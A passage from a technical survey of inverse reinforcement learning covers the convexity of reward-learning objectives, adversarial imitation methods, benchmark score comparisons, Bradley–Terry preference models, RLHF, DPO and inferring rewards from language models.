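|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 119 | 46 |

IQ-Learn's error doesn't shrink with a hundred times as much data, so noise can't be the cause. Kang and colleagues attribute the error to the missing Bellman requirement. The lack of a known reward probably contributes too, since behaviour alone doesn't determine the level of Q in each state.

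GLADIUS's better result than the nested fixed-point method is more surprising, because the latter had the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. Kang and colleagues point out that most of the data come from low mileages, where GLADIUS fits closely. Another likely reason is that GLADIUS was given the reward for replacement, since its estimate of that reward with 50 buses was within 0.002 of the true −5 at every mileage. The nested fixed-point method had to estimate the replacement reward from the data and got −4.81.

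GLADIUS did worse where data were scarce. Maintaining a bus at mileage 10 has a true reward of −10. With data from 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated −13.7 and the nested fixed-point method estimated −9.7. Such cases are rare, so errors in them barely affect the percentage error, but they would matter to someone asking what the manager would do if engines became much more expensive.

The case for GLADIUS is stronger in large state spaces. Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables with about 20 values each, which rules out any method that lists the states. With 1,000 buses, the error grew from 1.2% for two extra variables to 11.4% for 100. The convergence proof doesn't cover these tests, because a network with two hidden layers of ten units has at most about a thousand weights, far fewer than the number of distinct states in the data.

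Estimating the reward adds little when the goal is only imitation. On three standard control tasks, Kang and colleagues found that classification did about as well as GLADIUS or slightly better, except on a simulated lunar lander with very few demonstrations. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes.

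## Non-linear rewards and other ways convexity is lost

In the convex problems so far, the reward has usually been θ·f, with features f that the analyst fixed beforehand. Concavity depends only on how the unknown parameters enter the reward.

### What has to be linear

Suppose the reward is a table r with one unknown entry for every state-action pair. The dual objective is then

Σ μ_E(s,a) r(s,a) − V_r(s₀)

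where μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and V_r(s₀) is the soft value of the start state. The first term is linear in the table, and the soft value is convex in it for the same reason that it was convex in θ, so the whole objective is concave in r.

Concavity is preserved if every entry of the table is a fixed linear combination of the unknown weights, plus possibly a known constant, because moving along a straight line in the weights then moves the table along a straight line. The reward θ·f has this form. So does a kernel reward, Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k is a fixed measure of similarity to chosen reference points xᵢ and the αᵢ are unknown. A neural network also has this form if every layer except the last is frozen. The outputs of the last hidden layer are then the features, and the last layer's weights are θ.

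Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the linearity condition for the trajectory model, and one of their own rewards shows that it is slightly stricter than necessary. In that reward, θ is an ideal point in feature space, and a state's reward is

−½‖f(s) − θ‖² = θ·f(s) − ½‖f(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖²

The second term is a known number. The third term is non-linear in θ but has the same value at every step, so if all paths have the same number of steps, it cancels against Z(θ) and the likelihood is concave. If path lengths differ, the third term lowers the reward more for longer paths, and the likelihood may not be concave.

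A free table of rewards makes the problem convex but generalises badly. For the three commuter routes, the best table contains the logarithms of the shares (−0.92, −0.69 and −2.30) and gives no prediction for a new road. Any action that nobody took gets a reward of minus infinity. Features let the analyst apply what they learn on one road to similar roads, but someone has to choose the features. Many later methods learn them from the data instead, and the log-likelihood is then no longer concave.

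### A product of two parameters

Among commuters who avoid the toll road, five sixths take the main road and one sixth take the back road, which is six minutes longer. Suppose a tiny neural network computes the reward by multiplying the minutes by v and then by −u. The reward is then −uv per minute, and the log-odds of choosing the main road over the back road are 6uv.

The best fit has uv = log(5)/6 = 0.268. Both u = v = 0.518 and u = v = −0.518 achieve this, with an average log-likelihood of −0.451. Halfway between these two solutions, u and v are both zero, the model gives each road a probability of one half, and the average log-likelihood is −0.693. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave in u and v, because a concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

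With v fixed, the reward is linear in u and the problem is concave again. Freezing the earlier layers of a network restores concavity for the same reason. Losing concavity causes little trouble in this example, because every stationary point except u = v = 0 is a global optimum. A solver that starts exactly at u = v = 0 won't move, since the gradient is zero there, but a small perturbation is enough to move it away.

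The problem is worse if the network's first layer uses a standard non-linear unit, max(0, v × minutes). If v starts below zero, the output is zero for both roads and small changes in u or v have no effect, so the solver stops at a log-likelihood of −0.693 and slightly perturbing the weights doesn't help.

### Other unknowns

Even with a linear reward, the problem loses concavity if the analyst has to estimate certain other things at the same time.

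Convexity can be lost when the population contains several kinds of expert. Suppose half the drivers take a northern road on both recorded days, and the other half take a southern road on both. The analyst assumes two equally common types, for whom the northern road's reward is higher by θ₁ and θ₂ respectively. The values (2, −2) and (−2, 2) describe the same population with the labels swapped, and both give an average log-likelihood of −0.93 per driver. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives −1.39, so the log-likelihood is not concave. Hidden destinations cause a similar problem, because the analyst must sum a trip's probability under each possible destination before taking the logarithm.

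The usual remedy is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each driver belongs to each type and fitting each type's reward weights to all the drivers, with each driver counted in proportion to that probability. The fitting step has a concave objective and the likelihood never falls, but the result depends on the starting point. If the two types start with identical weights, the algorithm never separates them.

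Estimating the discount factor γ together with the reward weights can make the log-likelihood non-concave, because γ multiplies the weights. Suppose one action leads to a reward of θ a step later and the other leads to nothing, so the log-odds are γθ. The pairs (0.9, 1) and (0.5, 1.8) for (γ, θ) both give log-odds of 0.9, but their midpoint, (0.7, 1.4), gives 0.98. If log-odds of 0.9 fit the data best, the midpoint fits worse than either pair. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often treat the discount factor as known, though they sometimes estimate it. Since γ is a single number, an analyst can also solve the concave problem for θ at a few dozen fixed values of γ and compare how well the fitted policies predict people's actions.

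Giving each demonstrator a separate noise level also creates products of parameters. If demonstrator i chooses options with probability proportional to exp(βᵢ θ·f), the demonstrators' effective weights βᵢθ must be proportional to each other. For two demonstrators, the weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) satisfy this, as do (0, 2) and (0, 1). Averaging these two pairs gives (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), which are not proportional, so the set of admissible weights is not convex. Fitting separate weights for each demonstrator makes the log-likelihood concave again, but drops the assumption that they all want the same thing.

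When the dynamics are unknown, the model multiplies unknown transition probabilities by values that depend on θ. The analyst can avoid this by first estimating the transition probabilities from recorded moves and then holding them fixed. Rawat and Rust also describe a full likelihood that fits rewards and transition probabilities together. It can use the information that choices contain about people's expectations, but it is generally not concave. In one application they cite, Anderson and colleagues treated the reward of professional tennis servers as known (1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise) and instead estimated the servers' beliefs about where to aim.

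Gaps in the record can make the log-likelihood non-concave because the analyst has to sum over every way of filling them. The log-likelihood is then the logarithm of that sum minus log Z(θ), which is one convex function minus another, as in the example of the trip whose GPS signal failed at a junction. Missing actions don't always cause this difficulty. Zeng and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, the visited states are enough to compute the gradient of their likelihood. Their estimation problem remains concave if the reward is also linear.

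### Gaussian processes and deep networks

Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced a Gaussian-process reward in 2011. The method stores rewards u at a set of support points and interpolates between them. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward of a state with features f as

r(f) = K_{f,u} K_{u,u}⁻¹ u

The matrices K contain similarities between feature vectors, computed with a kernel. If the kernel is fixed, the reward is linear in u, and the Gaussian prior on u adds a concave quadratic term, so the dual objective is still concave. Learning the kernel's parameters, such as how fast similarity falls with distance, breaks this concavity.

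The 2011 work also introduced Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. In the version that Rusu and colleagues use, a cell has a reward of +1 near objects of two particular colours, −1 near the first colour alone and 0 elsewhere. No weighted sum of distances to the objects can reproduce this. But an analyst who knew the rule could make the reward linear by giving a weight of −1 to an indicator for "near the first colour" and +2 to an indicator for "near both". The case for non-linear methods is that analysts usually don't know which indicators to use.

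Wulfmeier and colleagues object that a Gaussian process becomes slow as the reward gets more complicated, because it needs more support points. They use a neural network instead, whose cost per prediction doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Training applies the chain rule:

gradient for the network = (expert's visits − model's visits) × (gradient of the reward with respect to the network's weights)

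Dynamic programming computes the first factor, the gradient with respect to the reward table. For the three commuter routes, a network that starts with equal rewards gets error signals of +0.07 for the toll road, +0.17 for the main road and −0.23 for the back road. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to move the three rewards in those directions. The linear model is the special case of a one-layer network.

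In their tests, 30% of the demonstrators' actions were random. The network performed about as well as the best existing methods on established benchmarks, and better on a new one with a more varied reward. They also used wider convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring cells, to learn from raw maps without hand-made spatial features.

### Training a sampler or an opponent

Wulfmeier and colleagues solve the MDP after every change in the reward, which is impractical for a robot with many continuous joints. *Guided Cost Learning*, by Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), instead estimates Z from sampled trajectories. After each change in the reward, it updates the sampling policy to favour trajectories that now score well, and it uses importance weights to correct for the remaining mismatch between the policy's distribution over trajectories and the model's. Finn and colleagues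 tested the method on simulated tasks and on a real robot, which learned to place dishes in a rack.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed the same year, replaces the estimate of Z with a classifier, called the discriminator, that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner gets more reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If a learner spreads drivers equally over the three commuter routes, the best discriminator gives a 55% probability that a toll-road trip came from a real driver, 60% for the main road and 23% for the back road, so the learner shifts towards the main road. Once the learner's shares match the real ones, the best discriminator gives 50% for every route, so it favours none of them and is useless as a reward.

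Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), changes the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. The probability that a pair came from the expert takes the form

exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the expert, the best f is log π_E(a|s), the log-probability of the expert's action. This is the same reward from which van der Laan and Kallus start. AIRL can also split f into a reward for the state and a term that doesn't affect behaviour, so that the reward carries over better to other environments.

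When the reward and policy are stored as tables, the game between them has two useful properties. For a given policy, the gap in return between expert and learner is linear in the reward, and for a given reward, entropy plus return is concave in the learner's occupancy measure. The game has the same solution as the dual problem. When the reward and policy are neural networks, neither property holds with respect to the networks' weights.

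Zeng and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated robots, giving each method one expert trajectory. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, GAIL scored 2,816, the expert scored 3,593, and behavioural cloning (plain classification of the expert's actions) scored 20. They left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly even after much tuning. In a separate test, they learned a reward on one four-legged robot and used it to train a partly disabled one. The disabled robot scored 130 when trained on AIRL's reward, 188 on the reward from their own method, and 320 on the true reward.

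### What Zeng and colleagues guarantee

The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues updates the policy and the reward in a single loop:

1. Compute the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy to the softmax of those values.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Change the reward parameters to raise the reward of the first trajectory relative to the second.

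The policy is never fully optimal for the current reward, so the gradient is slightly wrong. The proof limits this error by using small reward steps. Each policy update shrinks the policy's error by a factor of γ, so the policy can stay close to optimal if the reward changes slowly. Over K iterations with reward steps proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is at most a constant times 1/√K. At that rate, halving the typical gradient takes 16 times as many iterations.

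For a non-linear reward, a small gradient means only that the algorithm is near a stationary point. In the network with the product uv, the useless point u = v = 0 is a stationary point. The theorem also requires the reward's gradient to be bounded and to vary smoothly with the parameters. A unit that outputs max(0, v × minutes) has a kink, so its gradient does not vary smoothly.

For a linear reward, the likelihood that Zeng and colleagues use is concave, so any stationary point is a global optimum. But a small gradient doesn't always mean that the weights are close to their best values. When every commuter takes the toll road, the likelihood has no finite maximum, yet at weights of −2 per minute and 0 per toll, the model's average travel time is within about 0.001 minutes of the observed average. If a solver stops there, the weights it returns depend on its stopping rule.

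### Trust regions

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, aim for the stronger property that the likelihood never falls from one step to the next. They hold the current policy fixed while choosing the next reward, which replaces V_r(s₀) with that policy's entropy plus return. As a function of the reward table, the resulting approximation is the tangent plane to the dual objective at the current reward. The objective is concave and lies below its tangent planes, so the approximation overestimates it. They therefore subtract C times the largest change in any entry of the table, and prove that the result is a lower bound on the likelihood. The bound is exact at the current reward, so a step that raises the bound also raises the likelihood.

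The published constant C makes this guarantee almost empty, because the best step is to leave the reward unchanged. With four actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, C is about 4.4 million. If no reward changes by more than ε, the tangent approximation can rise by at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 40ε, so every change lowers the bound. This holds for any number of actions and any positive discount factor, because the formula always makes C larger than 2/(1−γ). Chen and colleagues say that C is often too large and makes the updates excessively small. They also mention that the bound can peak at the current reward, but treat this as outside the paper's scope.

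Zeng and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the gradient of the likelihood changes at most L times as fast as the parameters, for some constant L. If the policies are exact, a gradient ascent step with any step size below 2/L therefore raises the likelihood, unless the gradient is already zero. But the likelihood can rise at every step and still end at a poor local maximum.

The practical version, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with a coefficient that grows when the reward changes too much and shrinks when it changes too little. It also trains the policy only approximately, so the proof no longer applies. With a single expert trajectory, PIRO still had the best average score over five runs on four of five simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest of three mazes it scored 8.8, compared with 11.5 for the expert and 3.4 for the next best method.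 Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

### Scores that change between papers

Chen et al. and Zeng et al. both tested their methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and reported the same expert score. The table also includes f-IRL, a 2020 method that learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

| Method | Zeng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
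|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 760 | 1,632 |
| GAIL | 1,154 | 997 |
| IQ-Learn | 4,363 | 3,590 |
| f-IRL | 4,572 | 980 |
| Method of Zeng and colleagues | 4,984 | 5,383 |
| PIRO | – | 5,967 |
| Expert | 5,926 | 5,926 |

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, f-IRL reached 77% of the expert's score, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it reached only 17%. Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations and kept the original settings, except that they standardised batch sizes and training steps. It is unclear from the papers whether those changes explain the drop. Because a baseline's score can vary by 3,600 points, a lead of a few hundred points over it is weak evidence that a method is better. The IQ-Learn score in the first column comes from the original IQ-Learn paper, because Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce it.

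If two teams fit a linear reward and reach different likelihoods, either their data, features or dynamics differ or a solver hasn't converged. With a neural reward, the difference can also come from the random starting weights, architecture, step sizes or stopping time.

With linear rewards, the exact likelihood may be smooth and concave, but if the analyst approximates the values with a neural network, the solver works with an approximate likelihood that is neither. Rawat and Rust explain that such a network can have several local optima, so a small change in θ can make the fitted values jump.

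### How much the flexibility buys

Neither table of robot scores includes a linear reward, so these experiments don't show how much of the performance comes from non-linearity. The Google Maps study did include one, and the trajectory model's exact-match rate was less than one percentage point higher with a neural network.

Rusu and colleagues' main proposal is to measure the distance between f(s) and θ in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with radius. This makes the reward non-linear in θ, so the guarantee of a global optimum no longer applies, but the model has no more parameters than a linear one. On a 32×32 Objectworld grid with 50 objects, it led to better policies than both a linear reward and a neural network. This shows that the model copes well with raw distances as features, but not that it would beat a linear reward with suitable indicator features.

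They then fitted the models to visitors walking through a ceramics gallery in a Los Angeles museum. The hyperbolic and linear rewards had 15 parameters each, and the network had 1,601. With 18 training trajectories, the hyperbolic reward predicted most accurately where visitors went, but the test set had only four trajectories, too few for a firm ranking.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let each state-action pair have a distribution of rewards. They penalise a reward model when the learner's return distribution exceeds the expert's at any quantile, rather than comparing average returns. They prove that their method converges to a stationary point at the same rate as Zeng and colleagues' method.

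In one test, a simulated expert chose between two goals with high rewards, one reliable and one variable, and went to the reliable goal in nine of ten trials. The method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was more variable, but a lower average reward there would also explain these choices. The method could infer the variance because Wu and colleagues assumed, correctly in this case, that the expert disliked risk.

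The extra flexibility helped most when the experts were averse to risk. On a simulated running robot with occasional large penalties at high speed, Wu and colleagues' method scored 3,469, compared with 2,828 for behavioural cloning and 3,540 for the expert. An offline version of Zeng and colleagues' method scored only 826. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to its transition model, which was trained on data from risk-neutral behaviour. Without random penalties, Wu and colleagues' method scored 7,779, and the offline version of Zeng and colleagues' method scored 11,231 using additional data. With the same amount of data, the two methods scored about the same.

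Hand-made features may be impractical when the input is a camera image or a long list of joint angles. An analyst can still make the last stage of the fit reproducible by training a network, freezing all but its last layer, and refitting that layer with a squared penalty on the weights. If the analyst can compute the soft values exactly, the dual problem has exactly one solution, and anyone with the frozen features, the data and the transition probabilities can check it. Retraining the earlier layers from different random weights would still produce different features and possibly a different reward.

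## Log-linear models of comparisons and of text

The models so far compare what a person did with everything she could have done, so the partition function has a term for every alternative. If an analyst instead asks her which of two options she prefers, the partition function has only two terms. Companies that train language models collect much of their data about people's preferences this way.

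### Two options at a time

For options i and j, the log-linear model gives

P(i preferred to j) = exp(θ·fᵢ) / (exp(θ·fᵢ) + exp(θ·fⱼ)) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·(fᵢ − fⱼ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. With the weights fitted to the three commuter routes, 83% of drivers prefer the main road to the back road and 44% prefer the toll road to the main road. The odds within each pair are the same as when drivers choose among all three routes.

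Let xᵢ be the features of the preferred option in comparison i minus those of the other option. The log-likelihood is −Σ log(1 + exp(−θ·xᵢ)). Its curvature in a direction u is −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·xᵢ)², where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded answer. This is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave. Evaluating the log-likelihood requires computing two rewards per comparison, however many other options exist.

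Random environments cause no difficulty if people compare recorded trajectories by total reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Here x is the difference between two feature totals, and the transition probabilities don't appear in the likelihood. If people instead compare two actions by what they expect to follow, the model needs Q*, which is not linear in the reward weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume that Q* is a weighted sum of known features, which keeps the problem concave, but the weights then describe Q* rather than the reward.

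Some data sets contain rankings of K options. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of log-linear choices, first the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on. Its log-likelihood is concave too. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI instead treated the K(K−1)/2 pairs in each ranking as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that both methods converge to the true weights under suitable conditions, and that using the full ranking is more precise in large samples.

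### When the best weights are finite

Suppose ten drivers compare the main road with the back road, and ten others compare the toll road with the main road. The second group splits five to five, so a toll must be as bad as four minutes. If nine of the first group prefer the main road, the best weights are −0.37 per minute and −1.46 per toll. If all ten prefer it, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights move in the direction (−1, −4), as it did for the routes that nobody took.

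In general, a finite maximum exists exactly when every weighting δ that ranks some observed comparison correctly (δ·xᵢ > 0) also ranks another incorrectly (δ·xⱼ < 0).

The condition often fails when there are many features. For example, with 4,000 features and 3,000 comparisons whose difference vectors are linearly independent, some δ always satisfies δ·xᵢ = 1 for every comparison, whatever people answered. Penalizing the weights or limiting their length restores a finite maximum.

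### What comparisons guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao limit the length of θ to B and the length of each feature vector to L. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, then with d features, n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now a probability),

√(average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)²) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference between two options that people compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. It is small when some answers are nearly certain, and such answers carry little information. Raising LB from 1 to 3 cuts γ from 0.105 to 0.0025, so keeping the same bound requires about 1,800 times as many comparisons.

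They also derive a bound for the trajectory model by treating each recorded path as the winner among all paths from its start. This bound is proportional to the number of paths, so it is useless for a road network. It probably exaggerates the difficulty of estimating θ, because in large samples the precision of θ̂ depends on how much the features vary under the model, and the number of paths matters only through that variation.

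Neither bound covers options that differ from each other in ways people rarely compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example with four options, which could be four answers to a question:

| Answer | Contains an error | Courteous | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

Suppose people compare A with B a thousand times and B with C once. B wins the single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If it does, the fitted weight on errors is positive, and a learner who picks the answer with the highest fitted reward picks A or B. The true reward of either is at least 1 lower than that of D, so the expected loss is at least 0.27, however many more times people compare A with B.

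Their remedy is pessimism. For each answer, the learner finds the lowest reward relative to a reference answer over all weights reasonably consistent with the data, then picks the answer whose lowest relative reward is highest. With C as the reference, A and B look risky, and with enough comparisons the learner picks D. But the result depends on the reference. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's. Relative to B, the answers without an error look risky, and the learner always picks A or B.

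These guarantees hold only for fixed features, such as those from a language model with all but its last layer frozen. The developers of InstructGPT trained the other layers as well, which makes the log-likelihood non-concave. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao extend their bound to smooth non-linear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that grows with the reward's curvature in its parameters and doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed. The extended bound also applies only to the global maximum of the likelihood, which a solver may not find.

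### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (2024) models this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same states and actions without discounting. An end-of-sequence token leads to an absorbing state, and the only reward comes with that token. *CPGD* (2025) also describes a coarser version in which the whole response is one action.

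In text, each action has one certain outcome, so the trajectory and causal models coincide. The log-likelihood of recorded responses is also concave for linear rewards, so by this criterion text is as easy a case as the road map.

Z is harder to compute for text than for a road map. On a road map, the backward pass saves work because many routes share each junction. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix, so the states form a tree, and a backward pass takes at least as long as listing all the responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

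Dynamic programming would help if the reward counted only pairs of neighbouring tokens, because the state could then be just the last token. But such a reward can't measure whether an answer is correct.

Language models avoid computing Z by normalising one token at a time. At each prefix, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each normalising sum has 50,000 terms. The product of the token probabilities is the exact probability of the response, so the network represents a policy directly, like the classifiers in two-step estimation. Z becomes a problem only when deriving a policy from a reward.

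### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does start from a reward. Developers fit a reward r(x,y) for response y to prompt x, usually by the Bradley–Terry likelihood. They then tune the language model to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this tuning and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from π. The penalty keeps the model close to responses like those that people compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao see it as a practical form of pessimism.

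Dividing the objective by β gives

E[r(x,y)/β + log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

This is entropy plus the expected value of a reward r/β + log π_ref. The calculation that produced the log-linear model therefore applies again:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The reference model corresponds to Dudík and colleagues' default distribution, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from it. Sampling responses often gives a bad estimate of Z(x). Suppose β is 0.1 and one response in a million has a reward 2 higher than all the others. Its weight is e²⁰ times theirs, so it accounts for over 99% of Z(x), yet a sample of 10,000 responses will almost certainly miss it.

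### Cancelling Z

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) + β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))))

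Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with a trainable language model and maximises the likelihood of people's recorded preferences. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during tuning. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than standard RLHF did, and matched or improved on RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training.

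With this substitution, the model can still represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. Adding a function of the prompt alone to a reward does not change the predicted preferences or the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues show that every set of rewards that differ only by such a function contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

Small values of β require large changes in the model. If 80% of people prefer y₁, the odds are 4 to 1, and the tuned model has to multiply the odds of y₁ against y₂ by 4^(1/β), which is about a million for β = 0.1. If people compare each pair only once, a flexible enough model can rank every pair correctly, and the likelihood has no finite maximum. The KL penalty in the original problem doesn't prevent this, because β appears in DPO's likelihood only as a scale.

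DPO's log-likelihood can also fail to be concave without a neural network. If a table holds one score per whole response, the difference in log-probability between two responses is the difference in their scores, and the log-likelihood is concave. A language model instead scores single tokens and normalises the scores separately at each prefix. After two responses diverge, the logarithms of their normalising sums no longer cancel, and those of the rejected response enter the difference in log-probability with a plus sign. These logarithms are convex in the scores, so the log-likelihood need not be concave.

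### Rewards from example responses

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that comparisons can be noisy and expensive to collect. An alternative is to learn a reward from examples of good responses, which is IRL in its original sense. The standard way to use such examples is supervised fine-tuning, which is classification because it maximises the likelihood of each recorded token.

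Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as supervised fine-tuning plus a penalty. For each recorded token, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ[log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the bracketed term is the reward that the logits imply. Supervised fine-tuning, like any classification of actions, does not determine V or the implied rewards. The penalty links V at each prefix to V at the next.

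They fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a version of Google's PaLM 2, on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and the diversity of responses more. For a version of IQ-Learn that trained partly on the model's own responses, they also measured the rank correlation between a response's total implied reward and its task score.

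| Task | Score | IQ-Learn | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation | overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The reward was least informative where correctness is easiest to define. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues suggest this is because only the final number counts towards the score, while the reward covers every token.

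The penalty made each update on the largest T5 model take about a third longer, and sampling responses during training would have more than doubled the update time. In a test on the smallest T5, sampling hardly improved accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a model that can only append tokens cannot take back a mistake, so it has little to learn about recovering from one. GAIL, which trains the model against a discriminator, was unstable. On T5 it worked only when started from a checkpoint that had already been fine-tuned with supervision, and on PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilise.

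The supervised loss is convex in the logits when they are stored in a table. Adding the penalty can make the loss non-convex wherever an implied reward exceeds 1/(2λγ). This threshold is about 1 for the λ of 0.5 used on the Reddit summaries, if γ is close to 1. In practice a neural network produces the logits, so the loss is not convex in the network's weights even without the penalty.

### Getting a reward out of supervised fine-tuning

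Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for every token. Without discounting or a penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn reduces to the supervised likelihood, by the cancellation of V terms described earlier. The soft Bellman equations also give

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

so log π is the reward plus potential shaping and leads to the same policy.

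However, the demonstrations don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. In a tree, any two rewards with the same total on every complete response imply the same policy. Rewarding each token with its log-probability therefore fits the demonstrations as well as giving the sum of these log-probabilities as a single reward at the final token.

Li and colleagues use the reward log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s), where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a checkpoint from halfway through its training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so log π_SFT alone would favour short responses, and subtracting log π_half removes this bias. They then tune the model with REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each sampled token in proportion to the total reward from that token onwards.

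Li and colleagues used 100,000 example responses from the Open-Orca data set and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. On four tests of instruction-following, the new models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones and did at least as well as models trained with other methods that learn from demonstrations. In one illustration, they changed a correct factor of 1.2 in a worked calculation to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

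The formula for the optimal policy suggests another explanation of the improvement. If the KL penalty keeps the model near π_SFT, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT × (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β). This policy moves the model further in the direction that the second half of fine-tuning moved it, which may well improve responses even if the log-ratio is not anyone's reward.

The theory offers limited support. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence with supervised fine-tuning rules out. In its proof, the penalty's gradient is zero at the target reward, so with a squared penalty the target reward is zero whatever the expert does. Another result guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the estimated reward improves by more than 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is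 the number of tokens. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the estimated reward must improve by more than 10.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

IRL can also help an auditor infer what reward shaped a model. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used RLHF to make four small models (135 to 410 million parameters) less toxic. For each model, they paired 20,000 responses from before tuning with responses to the same prompts from after tuning, and fitted a reward that ranks the tuned response higher. They call one of their objectives maximum entropy IRL, but it is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with two terms in each partition function.

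The formula for π* explains why this can work. If one of two responses to a prompt x comes from the tuned model and the other from the reference model, the log-odds that y₁ rather than y₂ is the tuned one are log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)). If tuning reached the optimum, these log-odds equal the difference in reward divided by β. A sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough data then recovers the reward, up to a scale factor and an additive function of the prompt. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can compute these log-odds without fitting a model.

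The method of Patel and colleagues puts extra weight on failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. It finds them from the reward margin alone or with true toxicity labels as well. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 measures how well the reward classifies responses, and the last column gives the distance from the true reward after adjusting for scale and level.

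| Bradley–Terry fit | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |
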